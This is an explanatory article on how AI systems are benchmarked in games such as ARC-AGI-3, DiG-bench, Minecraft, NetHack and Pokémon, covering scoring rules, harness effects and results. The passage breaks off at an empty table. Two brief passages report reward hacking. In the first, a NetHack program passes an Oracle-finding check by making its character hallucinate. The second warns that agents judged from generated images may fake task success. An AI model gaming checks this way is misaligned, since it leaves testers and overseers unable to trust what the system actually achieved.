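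The first level of each game is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers also checked that the games differed. They treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs.

### Keeping luck out

A player who presses keys at random almost never finishes a long puzzle but can finish a short one by luck. ARC Prize therefore ran random players on every game. A game passed the first check if they solved no level within 50,000 steps, and the second if they solved no level after the tutorial within a million. ARC Prize also mapped the positions each level could reach, estimated the chance that a random player would win, and capped that chance at 1 in 10,000.

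A million steps of random play can miss the fact that a level is winnable by chance. If an attempt lasts 100 steps, a million steps allow 10,000 attempts. A level that a random player wins once in 10,000 attempts on average would still pass the check 37% of the time, so the separate estimate of the odds is useful.

The rules for tutorial levels are less consistent. A random player wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 attempts, far above the limit. Elsewhere in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, the designers accept that random players will sometimes pass a tutorial.

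### Which information is missing?

ARC-AGI-3 has one player, so there are no opponents with hidden cards or moves. The player can see the whole screen but doesn't know the rules or the goal, which makes the information incomplete in Harsanyi's sense.

Some of the games also seem to store facts that the picture does not show. When ARC Prize's software maps a level, it identifies each position by the picture together with a "hidden state". The game may still be one of perfect information, because ARC Prize describes the games as deterministic. A player who knew the rules and the starting position, and remembered every move, could therefore work out the hidden state. A player who doesn't know the rules can't as easily tell whether a surprising result comes from an unknown rule or from something the picture leaves out.

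### How the score works

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player on the number of actions as well as the number of levels completed. Thinking is free, and only moves in the game count. For each completed level, let *h* be the human baseline and *a* the number of actions the AI system took. The level score is

S = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)².

Each level's weight equals its number, so level 2 counts twice as much as level 1. A game's score is the weighted average of its level scores, with unfinished levels counted as 0. This score cannot exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight, so an agent can't make up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others.

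Suppose a game has six levels and an agent completes the first four, using twice as many actions as a human on each. Each completed level scores (1/2)², or 0.25. The weights of the first four levels total 10, and those of all six total 21, so the agent scores 0.25 × 10/21, or about 12%. If it had matched human efficiency on those four levels, it would have scored 10/21, or about 48%.

An agent that cleared all six levels with twice as many actions as a human would score 25%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent failed to solve a game or that it used many more actions than a human to solve it. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. Finishing the level at that point would earn 4%.

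The paper's text gives the maximum level score as 1.15, but its formula caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows scores of up to 1.32. This affects only the scores of agents that are faster than the baseline.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported launch scores of 100% for humans and 0.26% for leading AI systems. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished, so the human score does not mean that a typical person finishes every game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who completed it, which leaves out everyone who got stuck. OpenAI estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

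### From under 1% to 100%

The table lists the main results. "Standard" is ARC Prize's own harness, and "Provider Adapter" is a harness that uses memory features built by the model's developer.

| Date | System | Score | Games | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | StochasticGoose | 12.58% | 3 hidden preview games | None; built for the contest |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Semi-private | Standard |
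| Spring 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Semi-private | Standard |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Semi-private | Standard |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Semi-private | Standard |
| 29 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.3% | Public | OpenAI's own |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Semi-private | Standard |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | Semi-private | Provider Adapter |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | Semi-private | Provider Adapter |

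StochasticGoose used a small neural network, rather than a language model, to predict which actions would change the picture, then tried those more often. It cleared 18 levels but needed 255,964 actions in all. Blind Squirrel, which took second place with a score of 6.71%, mapped the positions it had seen and avoided actions that led in circles. ARC Prize concluded that some preview games were too easy to solve by trying things at random and made the later games harder to solve that way, so the fall in scores from 12.58% to under 1% does not mean that AI systems got worse.

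ARC Prize's *Results* page shows that other developers soon caught up with GPT-6 Astra. In November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%. The page doesn't name the harnesses, but *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a provider adapter. Many smaller models still did badly. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55% that month.

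ARC Prize's competition is a separate test of open-source systems that can run offline. Tufa Labs, the team behind StochasticGoose, won it in December with a score of 72.56%, according to Faisal.

### Why the models failed in spring

For ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, staff studied 160 recorded games by the two models. They used other AI models to compare each recording with a written solution, then checked the findings by hand. Three kinds of failure were common:

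- A model noticed what an action did but not how it helped. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 found within six steps that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never combined the two to copy the target picture.
- A model mistook the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 treated ls20 as Breakout, a game about hitting a ball at bricks.
- A model passed a level for the wrong reason. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions while assuming that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus 4.7 kept using the wrong rule.

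When the models failed, Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it, while GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea and then moved on to another. In a game about mirror images, for example, GPT-5.5 identified the reflection but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger and Pong.

The harness may have caused some of this. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders found that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them. Without that reasoning, a model is likely to keep reopening questions it has already settled, as GPT-5.5 did.

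The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell it could hold about 42 pictures, and some levels take more than that.

### One model, two scores

OpenAI changed both settings, keeping the private reasoning and using "compaction", which replaces old parts of a long conversation with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

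The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two models played different sets of games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes the public games as easier than the semi-private ones, while the organization's testing policy describes them as harder. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description.

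François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, replied that a harness must not contain knowledge of the benchmark, but that general settings available to every customer are acceptable. An earlier experiment at Duke University shows why he objects to harnesses that contain such knowledge. Researchers built a harness using three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, but on yet another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

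From September, ARC Prize reported results under both harnesses. The Standard harness passes on only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
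| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The usual comparison of Astra's scores, 62.7% without the Provider Adapter and 99.9% with it, uses the best result from each setup, at different levels of reasoning effort. The gap is at least 35 percentage points at every level. Astra did better with the adapter at no reasoning effort than without it at maximum effort, so memory mattered more than extra thinking. With effort set to "none", there should be little private reasoning to keep, so a fuller record of the game itself probably helped too.

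Human testers remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the Provider Adapter more closely matches the conditions they played under. ARC Prize still considers the Standard harness useful because it is the same for every developer's model, and expects a future system with general intelligence to manage with it.

Better memory also cut the cost of the test at high effort from $40,705 to $18,817, or about $342 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

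### How Astra played

Astra wrote its notes in a compact shorthand. In one game, it recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to two coloured mechanisms. In another, it kept track of the turn, the character's position, the direction it faced and whether it was carrying anything. Compact notes are especially useful in the Standard harness, where a model has little else to carry forward. Claude Opus 5 wrote this way before Astra did. The Decoder reported in July that the model had turned puzzles into algebra and worked out equations for reflections.

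With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people. Instead, the leading models tended either to miss how a game worked or to work it out and play about as efficiently as a person.

ARC Prize also tried Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In a maze with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, a second for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. It then compared the programs' predictions with what happened. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize credits these results to the model and its tools together.

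### What the result shows

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence. It defines that as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The real world is more complex and open-ended than the games, which have fixed rules and definite goals.

Another reason for caution is that Astra's developers could have trained it on ARC-AGI-3's public games or on imitations of them. According to *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Astra's training data runs to April 2026, a month after ARC-AGI-3's launch. Google's Gemini 3 had probably seen puzzles like ARC Prize's earlier ones in training. Those puzzles used numbers to stand for colours, and Gemini 3 used the correct colours in its reasoning although the prompt never mentioned them.

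Memorising the public games would not be enough to solve the semi-private ones, which use many different mechanisms. ARC Prize sends the semi-private games to developers' servers under agreements that forbid keeping the data, but accepts that some may leak over time. This makes a score of 99.9% weaker evidence of learning from scratch than it would be for a model trained before the launch, though it does not show that Astra had seen the answers.

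### DiG-bench removes the pictures

Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) suspected that ARC-AGI-3 partly tests vision, so for *DiG-bench* they made 70 games in which the player sees a short string of text, usually one line, and has to discover the rules and the goal. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, liars start telling the truth when truth-tellers outnumber them.

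Each level has a step limit, and a player who runs out of steps loses a life. Many games have a "creative mode" where the player can experiment without using up steps or lives. DiG-bench does not reward speed, so players can experiment carefully without penalty as long as they stay within the limits. At least one person finished every game on a first attempt, though some took more than an hour.

Claude Opus 5 won 50 of the 70 games, the most of any model tested on the full set, and Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18. Battleday and colleagues then gave Gemini a short description of each game's rules and winning condition, with no advice on strategy. It won 69 games and almost stopped using creative mode. This is good evidence that the missing rules made the games hard, rather than the planning. Some of the games hide part of their state, but this caused Gemini little trouble once it knew the rules.

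Battleday and colleagues also rewrote five public ARC-AGI-3 games as text. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level, although it scored only 0.4% on the separate semi-private games used for the official ARC-AGI-3 score. They suggest that the pictures caused part of the difficulty. But the rewritten games could not copy the originals exactly, and the DiG-bench harness kept the model's reasoning between moves, while ARC Prize's did not. Keeping that reasoning may have helped the model as much as the change from pictures to text.

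General-purpose coding harnesses did not help on DiG-bench's 20 hardest games. Claude Opus 5 did no better in the Prime Agent harness than in the basic one, although Prime Agent had reached 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games.

### Schema writes the rules as code

Zeng and colleagues built a harness, Schema, that has a language model write down its theory of a game as a working program. It repeats four steps:

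1. The model writes or revises a program that predicts what each action will do.
2. Schema runs the program on every past move and reports any wrong predictions.
3. The model picks a target, and Schema searches for a route to it inside the program, without using any moves in the real game.
4. Schema carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction fails.

Under this procedure, a model would soon drop a wrong theory like the one Opus 4.7 got stuck on, because it revises its program after the first failed prediction. A working program also lets the model plan by search, as a chess engine does.

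On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored about 20% in the official harness, 58.7% in Anthropic's coding harness and 99.2% with Schema. With Schema, it finished all 25 games and used 57% as many actions as the human baseline. Fable 5's training data ends in January 2026, before the games launched, so it can't have memorised solutions published afterwards. But Schema's designers could study the public games, so ARC Prize does not accept scores on them as a measure of progress.

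To find out which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines.

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No check against past moves | 62.3% |
| No search for a plan | 59.2% |
| Theory in ordinary prose instead of code | 58.8% |
| No check during the plan | 52.4% |

Checking predictions while carrying out a plan mattered most. In the game ls20, the player can refuel at each station only once. Without the check, the model treated the stations as reusable, continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, and ran out of energy at an empty station.

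Schema also worked on games from other designers. With GPT-6 Astra at medium effort, it won 19 of the 21 public DiG-bench games, compared with 11 for the basic harness. At maximum effort, the gap narrowed to 21 wins against 19. Schema's advantage was clearer in lost lives, which fell from 96 to 34 at medium effort.

Zeng and colleagues' longest test used MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze with 256 rooms and 100 gems. After 20,673 actions, Astra had collected 30 gems with Schema and 23 with Codex, OpenAI's coding harness. Astra had learned early that a player on ice slides until something stops them. About 25,000 actions later, it met a new ice maze, added the layout to its program, and found a 38-action route that reached the gem on the first try.

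## Can open-ended worlds be classified in the same way?

Some of the labels used for chess and poker also fit Minecraft. Most of the world is hidden until the player explores it, the layout is randomly generated, and everyone acts in real time. The labels that depend on payoffs don't fit, because Minecraft has no rule for ranking outcomes. If one player builds a castle and another breeds sheep, neither has won. Killing a dragon brings up the credits, but the game continues afterward.

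Much of game theory doesn't apply to a world without payoffs. Nash equilibrium and exploitability, for example, are undefined because both depend on what players gain or lose. In reinforcement learning terms, Minecraft has states, actions and a transition function but no reward function. If a tester sets the reward to 0 everywhere, every policy earns 0, including one that stands still.

"Best play" therefore has no meaning until a tester adds a goal, and the goal also determines other labels. Suppose Ann and Ben share a Minecraft world. If the tester rewards them both for the height of a single tower, they have identical interests. If the first to find a diamond wins and the other loses, the game is zero-sum. The map is equally hidden in both cases. The world mostly determines information, chance and move order, but the tester sets the payoffs, the reward and when the game ends.

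### Three meanings of "open-ended"

A world can be open-ended because it has no fixed end, like Minecraft, where players choose what to do and when to stop.

Other games generate new content but keep the same goal. In NetHack, for example, the player always has to fetch an amulet from deep in the dungeon and escape with it. The best strategy is therefore well defined as the one most likely to win, although nobody can calculate it.

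Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if it keeps producing artefacts that are both novel and learnable to some observer. Artefacts could be tasks, aircraft designs or game strategies. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting artefact *T* after seeing the first *t* artefacts, and let E be the average over any randomness.

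- The system is novel if, for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a later artefact *T*′ with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]. Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- It is learnable if E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*. Seeing more artefacts makes any later one easier to predict.

A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned its statistics. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, it stays novel but is not learnable, because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

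Under this definition, a game and the system that learns to play it can be classified differently. Go has fixed rules and a definite end, but Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo's training as open-ended because it kept producing strategies that surprised experts and that they could learn from. Minecraft's endless landscape might not qualify, since a player who has learned how the game generates terrain may find little new in it. The classification also depends on how long the observer watches. DeepMind's AdA learned from a space of 25 billion task variants, but after about a month of training it began to gain fewer new abilities.

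### Twelve steps to a diamond

The best-known test in Minecraft is to find a diamond, starting with nothing in a newly generated world. Experienced players take about 20 minutes. A diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which requires iron, and so on back to chopping down a tree. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, gave a learning program 1 point for the first time it obtained each of these items in an episode:

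1. Log
2. Plank
3. Stick
4. Crafting table
5. Wooden pickaxe
6. Cobblestone
7. Stone pickaxe
8. Iron ore
9. Furnace
10. Iron ingot
11. Iron pickaxe
12. Diamond

An episode ended when the player died or after 36,000 steps, which is 30 minutes at 20 steps a second. If only the diamond earned a point, at most one of those steps would be rewarded. With the list, up to 12 steps can earn a point, which is still sparse. The program also lost 0.01 points for each heart of health it lost and regained them when it recovered. A tester could make the reward dense by giving points for every block dug, but a program could then score well just by digging.

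The intermediate points matter because the agent discounts later rewards. Hafner and colleagues set the discount factor to 0.997 per step, so a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, and a diamond 20 minutes away counts for practically nothing.

The list also changes the goal. A program that made an iron pickaxe in every episode but never found a diamond would average about 11 points, while one that found a diamond in half its episodes and died at once in the others would average 6.

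### Dreamer's diamonds

The learning program, Dreamer, does most of its practice inside its own model of the game:

1. Dreamer plays and stores what happens.
2. It trains a "world model", a neural network that predicts what each action will lead to, including any reward.
3. It uses the world model to simulate short sequences of about 15 steps, less than a second of play.
4. A second network estimates the reward to come after each sequence ends, and a third learns to choose actions that lead to higher totals.

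*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, the version published in *Nature* in 2025, reports that all ten of Dreamer's training runs found diamonds within 100 million steps. Dreamer was the first program to find diamonds without human examples or a planned series of easier tasks. It also had no bonus for novelty, unlike many of the programs that explored Montezuma's Revenge. The three other learning programs tested never found a diamond.

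Finding a diamond at some point in training is much easier than finding one reliably. By the end of training, Dreamer found one in only 0.4% of episodes. Its average score was 9.1, compared with 7.1 for the best of the other programs.

Dreamer played with simplified controls. It could craft an item with a single action, and blocks broke faster than usual because a program that chooses its actions partly at random would rarely hold a button down for hundreds of steps.

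Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) removed this help and set a different challenge in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their program, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play and never practised in the real game.

| | Dreamer | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from | 100 million steps of its own play | Recorded human play |
| Controls | Simplified crafting and digging | Ordinary mouse and keyboard |
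| Time limit | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Guidance during the test | A record of items obtained so far | A fixed sequence of prompts for the next item |
| Episodes with a diamond | 0.4% | 0.7% |

Every other row differs too, so the last row does not show that Dreamer 4 is better at finding diamonds. Dreamer 4's 0.7% also comes from only seven episodes out of 1,000, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 1.4%. Its results on earlier items are more informative. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes, compared with 11% for a program built on Google's Gemma 3 model and trained on the same recordings. After making the pickaxe, Dreamer 4 found a diamond only about one time in 40.

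### Crafter's list of achievements

Crafter is a simplified, two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. It has 22 achievements, such as drinking water, defeating a zombie and collecting a diamond, and a program gets a point the first time it unlocks each one in an episode. Some are available almost immediately, so a program that has just started training gets feedback much sooner than it would if only the diamond counted.

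Testers also have to decide how to combine the achievements into a score. Crafter's original rule is

score = exp((1/*N*) Σ ln(1 + *s*ᵢ)) − 1,

where *s*ᵢ is the percentage of episodes in which the program unlocks achievement *i*, and *N* is the number of achievements. Suppose there are only two, wood and diamond. Program A always gets wood and never a diamond, while program B gets each half the time. An ordinary average gives both programs 50. Crafter's rule gives A about 9 and B 50, because it puts more weight on rare achievements.

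*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a test of language models on six games, used the simpler method for Crafter, scoring it by the share of achievements unlocked. The same play can therefore earn very different scores under the two methods.

### Measuring progress in NetHack

NetHack has a set goal, retrieving an amulet, but almost every AI system would score 0 on a test that counted only wins. The game also awards points during play, which makes feedback much more frequent. However, a player can collect points by fighting easy monsters near the surface without getting any closer to the amulet.

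BALROG replaces the points with a progress score. It takes the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level (a measure of the character's strength) that the model reached, and uses records of human games to estimate how often people who got that far went on to win. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) also uses this score and explains that level 1 on both scales counts as 0% and winning the game counts as 100%.

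A model's score can overstate its chances of winning. People who reach a deep level have usually prepared for it, but a model that runs down every staircase may reach the same level with a weak character and die there. A score of 20% does not mean that the model would win one game in five or that it has finished a fifth of the game.

In 2024 the best model on NetHack, OpenAI's o1-preview, averaged 1.5%. GPT-4o often died from eating rotten food, although it correctly described the danger when asked. Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-LONG*, report much higher scores for newer models:

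| System | Progress | How the score was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, BALROG harness | 1.5% | Average |
| GPT-5.2, Glyphbox harness | 12.56% | Best of 37 episodes |
| GPT-6 Astra, BALROG leaderboard | 20.61% | Best of 5 episodes |
| GPT-5.6, PRO-LONG | 25.66% | Best of 10 first episodes |
| Kimi K3, PRO-LONG | 37.9% | Best episode in 15 series of five |
| GPT-5.6, PRO-LONG | 40.8% | Best episode in 10 series of five |

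The best score from many attempts is usually higher than the best from a few, so the table cannot be used to rank the models. The harnesses also differ. BALROG's own harness shows a model its last 16 observations and provides no tools, while Glyphbox finds routes and explores automatically. PRO-LONG records every observation and action in a file that the model can search with code.

Fox and colleagues' comparison with and without that file is more reliable. They had each model play series of five episodes and averaged the best score from each series. GPT-5.6 scored 24.5% with the file and 13.5% without it, and Kimi K3 scored 11.3% and 5.1%. The file made little difference in the first episode, when there was no earlier game to consult, so most of the gain seems to come from using past games. However, all five episodes in a series had the same random seed, so a model may have benefited from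 knowing that particular dungeon as well as from learning to play better.

A progress score can also go wrong when a program learns to pass the check without reaching the goal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a program whose task was to find the Oracle, a character in NetHack. It passed the test in 40% of attempts by taking a drug that made its character hallucinate. Monsters then looked like other characters, and the test counted a success when something that looked like the Oracle was next to the player.

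### Pokémon adventures

The Pokémon role-playing games have a fixed story, but players can wander, train and retry battles for as long as they like. Besides winning battles, they have to find their way between towns, solve puzzles and remember what to do next over tens of hours of play.

In March 2025 an independent developer, Joel Zhang, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro's attempt at Pokémon Blue. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, says that the model finished the game after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness. A second run with a fixed harness took 406.5 hours. That run also used a newer version of the model, so the improvement can't be credited to the harness alone.

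Gemini relied heavily on the harness, which turned the screen into text using data from the game's memory and kept a map of the places the model had seen. The model could also call on separate copies of itself, with their own instructions, to plan routes and solve boulder puzzles. The result shows that Gemini could finish the game with this harness, but not how far it would have got from the screen alone.

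*PokéAI* (Liu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) proposes an even more structured harness for Pokémon Red. One language-model agent sets the next goal, a second carries it out, and a third checks whether it succeeded. The harness divides the adventure into tasks, which is one of the main difficulties of an open-ended game. The paper's first results are from battles, the part of the game with the clearest goal.

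Hours are also a poor unit for comparing runs, since a slow model takes longer even if it makes the same moves. Counting actions would remove that problem, but a harness that lets a model walk to a distant town in one action would still give it an advantage over a model that must use an action for every step.

### Worlds generated by a model

Programmers wrote the rules of Minecraft and NetHack, although the software generates the maps. Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, instead uses a neural network to generate each image of a three-dimensional world in response to the player's actions. A user can create a world from a short description. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the worlds stay largely consistent for several minutes, and Genie 3's visual memory goes back about one minute.

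DeepMind tests its SIMA agents in these worlds by giving them instructions to follow. InfoQ (2025) describes how the company trained a small Gemini model for SIMA 2 to turn images and instructions into keyboard and mouse actions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that SIMA 2 could orient itself and act sensibly towards goals in Genie 3 worlds it had never seen. After learning from human demonstrations, it also improved by trial and error, with feedback from Gemini.

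Generated worlds offer an almost unlimited supply of unfamiliar places, which makes memorisation difficult. They are harder to use as tests for three reasons.

A generated world may not have one fixed set of rules for a player to learn or a tester to analyse. In an ordinary game, a chest behind a wall stays there until something moves it, but in a generated world it may vanish once it is no longer in the model's memory, even if the player remembers it. A 20-minute search for a diamond would last far longer than Genie 3's memory.

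The available actions may be limited. Hafner and colleagues could not compare Genie 3 with Dreamer 4's world model on Minecraft tasks, because Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and a general "interact" command. They had a person attempt 16 tasks in several generated versions of Minecraft. The person completed 14 in Dreamer 4's world and 5 in the best rival, Oasis. Oasis tended to add large structures when the person placed a few blocks, so an agent asked to build a wall there might get one it had not built.

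Success is also harder to check in a world made of generated images. Minecraft's software keeps an exact list of what the player is carrying, but a generated world has no such list, so a person or another AI model has to judge from the pictures. A program trained on those judgements may learn to produce convincing pictures without completing the task, much as the NetHack program learned to hallucinate the Oracle.

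### Are these worlds closer to real work?

Paglieri and colleagues argue that long games such as NetHack are useful tests of AI agents. In 2024 most tests of agents lasted no more than a few dozen exchanges, while many real tasks take far more. A full game of NetHack takes tens of thousands of turns, and the player has to explore, manage supplies and recover from mistakes. GPT-4o's deaths from eating rotten food support the argument, because the model would have correctly answered a test question about whether rotten food is dangerous.

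This argument still rests on resemblance. To confirm it, researchers would have to show that models that score higher in these worlds also do better at real jobs, after allowing for their general ability. Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, is more cautious. In NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*, he calls playing in real time from images alone "hard mode" but says the real world is both harder and easier than video games.

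Results can also be hard to compare, which is a more immediate problem, as two 2026 studies of NetHack show. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) let models revise their own notes, skills and tools over 40 rounds, with ten new games at each stage. Claude Opus 5.5's average score rose from about 2,000 points to about 6,000, but GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from about 570 to 420. Both groups ran GPT-5.6 in the Codex harness, but Fox and colleagues found that it benefited greatly from its past games.

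These findings need not conflict. Singh and colleagues used the game's own points, new dungeons and notes written by the model, while Fox and colleagues used BALROG's progress score, repeated seeds and a complete record of play. Any of these differences could explain why the results differ, and one score can't be converted into the other.

Averages over several games hide similar differences. According to Epoch AI's *BALROG* page, three of BALROG's six games score each task as all or nothing, and the other three give partial credit. A score of 50% means completing half the tasks in one game, half the achievements in Crafter, and, in NetHack, making enough progress to give a human player an even chance of winning.

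A weaker objection is that testers choose the goals. Employers and customers choose goals in real work too, and a test can still be fair if every model gets the same goal. Scores are hard to compare because researchers often change the goal, the controls, the harness and the number of attempts all at once. Epoch AI avoids some of this in its test based on Earthborne Rangers, an open-world card game with a long campaign. It normally gives each model ten attempts. The model knows that only the better of its last two attempts will count, so it can use the first eight to explore.

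## Do the categories predict which systems do well?

If games of perfect and imperfect information require different skills, a model's chess results should predict its checkers results better than its poker results. Game Arena now covers enough games and models to check this.

### One ranking for ten games

By November 2026, 39 language models had played 147,015 matches across Game Arena's ten games. Plomecka and colleagues combine the results into one ranking, giving every game the same total weight regardless of how many matches were played. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (361), Claude Fable 5.2 (356) and GPT-6 Astra (313). The same four models stay at the top if any one game is left out.

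The table shows how the top ten models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 13th overall, placed in each game. The first five games have perfect information, and the last five hide some information from the players. Places are out of 39, except in poker (28) and Word Association (37). A dash means the model has no rating.

| Model | Chess | Checkers | Four in a Row | Dots and Boxes | Lines of Action | Poker | Dark Hex | Bargaining | Word Association | Coin Game |
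|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1 | 1 | 1 | 39 | 1 | – | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 5 | 11 | 2 | 5 | 3 | – | 4 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | – | 12 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 18 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 | 7 | 16 | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 5 | – | 19 | 7 | 6 | 11 |
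| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 11 | 1 | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 9 | 30 | – | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 23 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 22 | 9 | – | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 7 | 16 | 8 | 13 | 15 | 27 | 14 | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13 | 27 | 23 | 18 | 11 | 2 | 8 | 12 | 8 | 12 |

Gemini 4 Carbon is first or second in eight games but last in Dots and Boxes. Plomecka and colleagues do not explain this. Carbon wrote more than twice as much per turn in that game as any other model, so it may have run into a limit on time or length, but that is a guess. None of the top three models has a rating in poker, the best-known game of hidden information, so the combined ranking does not show how well they would play it.

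Models also differ more in individual games than in the combined ranking. Within a single game, the average rating gap between two models is 235 points, so the stronger one should score about 0.79 per match. In the combined ranking, the average gap is only 92 points, or about 0.63 per match, because models that lead in some games trail in others.

### Do the games group by information?

Twenty-six models have ratings from Plomecka and colleagues in all ten games. When these models are ranked by their ratings in each game, the rank correlation averages 0.66 between two perfect-information games, 0.49 between two hidden-information games, and 0.55 between one game of each type. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models ranked in the same order in both games.

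The perfect-information games therefore form a loose group. The hidden-information games don't, because results on them agree with each other slightly less, on average, than with results on the perfect-information games. The next table gives the averages for each game.

| Game | Average correlation with the (other) perfect-information games | Average correlation with the (other) hidden-information games |
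|---|---|---|
| Four in a Row | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Dots and Boxes | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Chess | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Lines of Action | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Checkers | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Dark Hex | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Word Association | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Coin Game | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Bargaining | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Poker | 0.33 | 0.30 |

Dark Hex behaves like a board game, as the human raters' skill scores suggested it might. Poker has little in common with any other game on the list, including the others that hide information. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had already found that the models that gave the best value for money were broadly the same in chess and Werewolf, but not in poker.

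Luck explains some of poker's low correlations. Twenty-four of the 28 models have poker ratings within 175 points of each other, so small errors can change their order. Chess ratings span more than 1,600 points. But luck probably doesn't explain the largest reversals. Gemini 3.5 Flash is sixth in chess and fifth in Dark Hex but last in poker, 187 points behind the next model.

Some individual models fit the categories. GPT-5.5 ranks in the top three in all five hidden-information games and between 7th and 16th in the others. GPT-6 Astra doesn't fit them, because it ranks first in poker but 18th in Dark Hex, and both are hidden-information games.

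### Claude Opus 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol

Claude Opus 5 scored 247 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 243 in Game Arena's first combined ranking, which covered 23 models. Plomecka and colleagues used the pair to show how two models can reach nearly the same total in different ways. The table gives the results of the two models' 378 matches against each other and how much reasoning each model wrote per turn.

| Game | Hidden information? | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins | Which model wrote more reasoning |
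|---|---|---|---|---|---|
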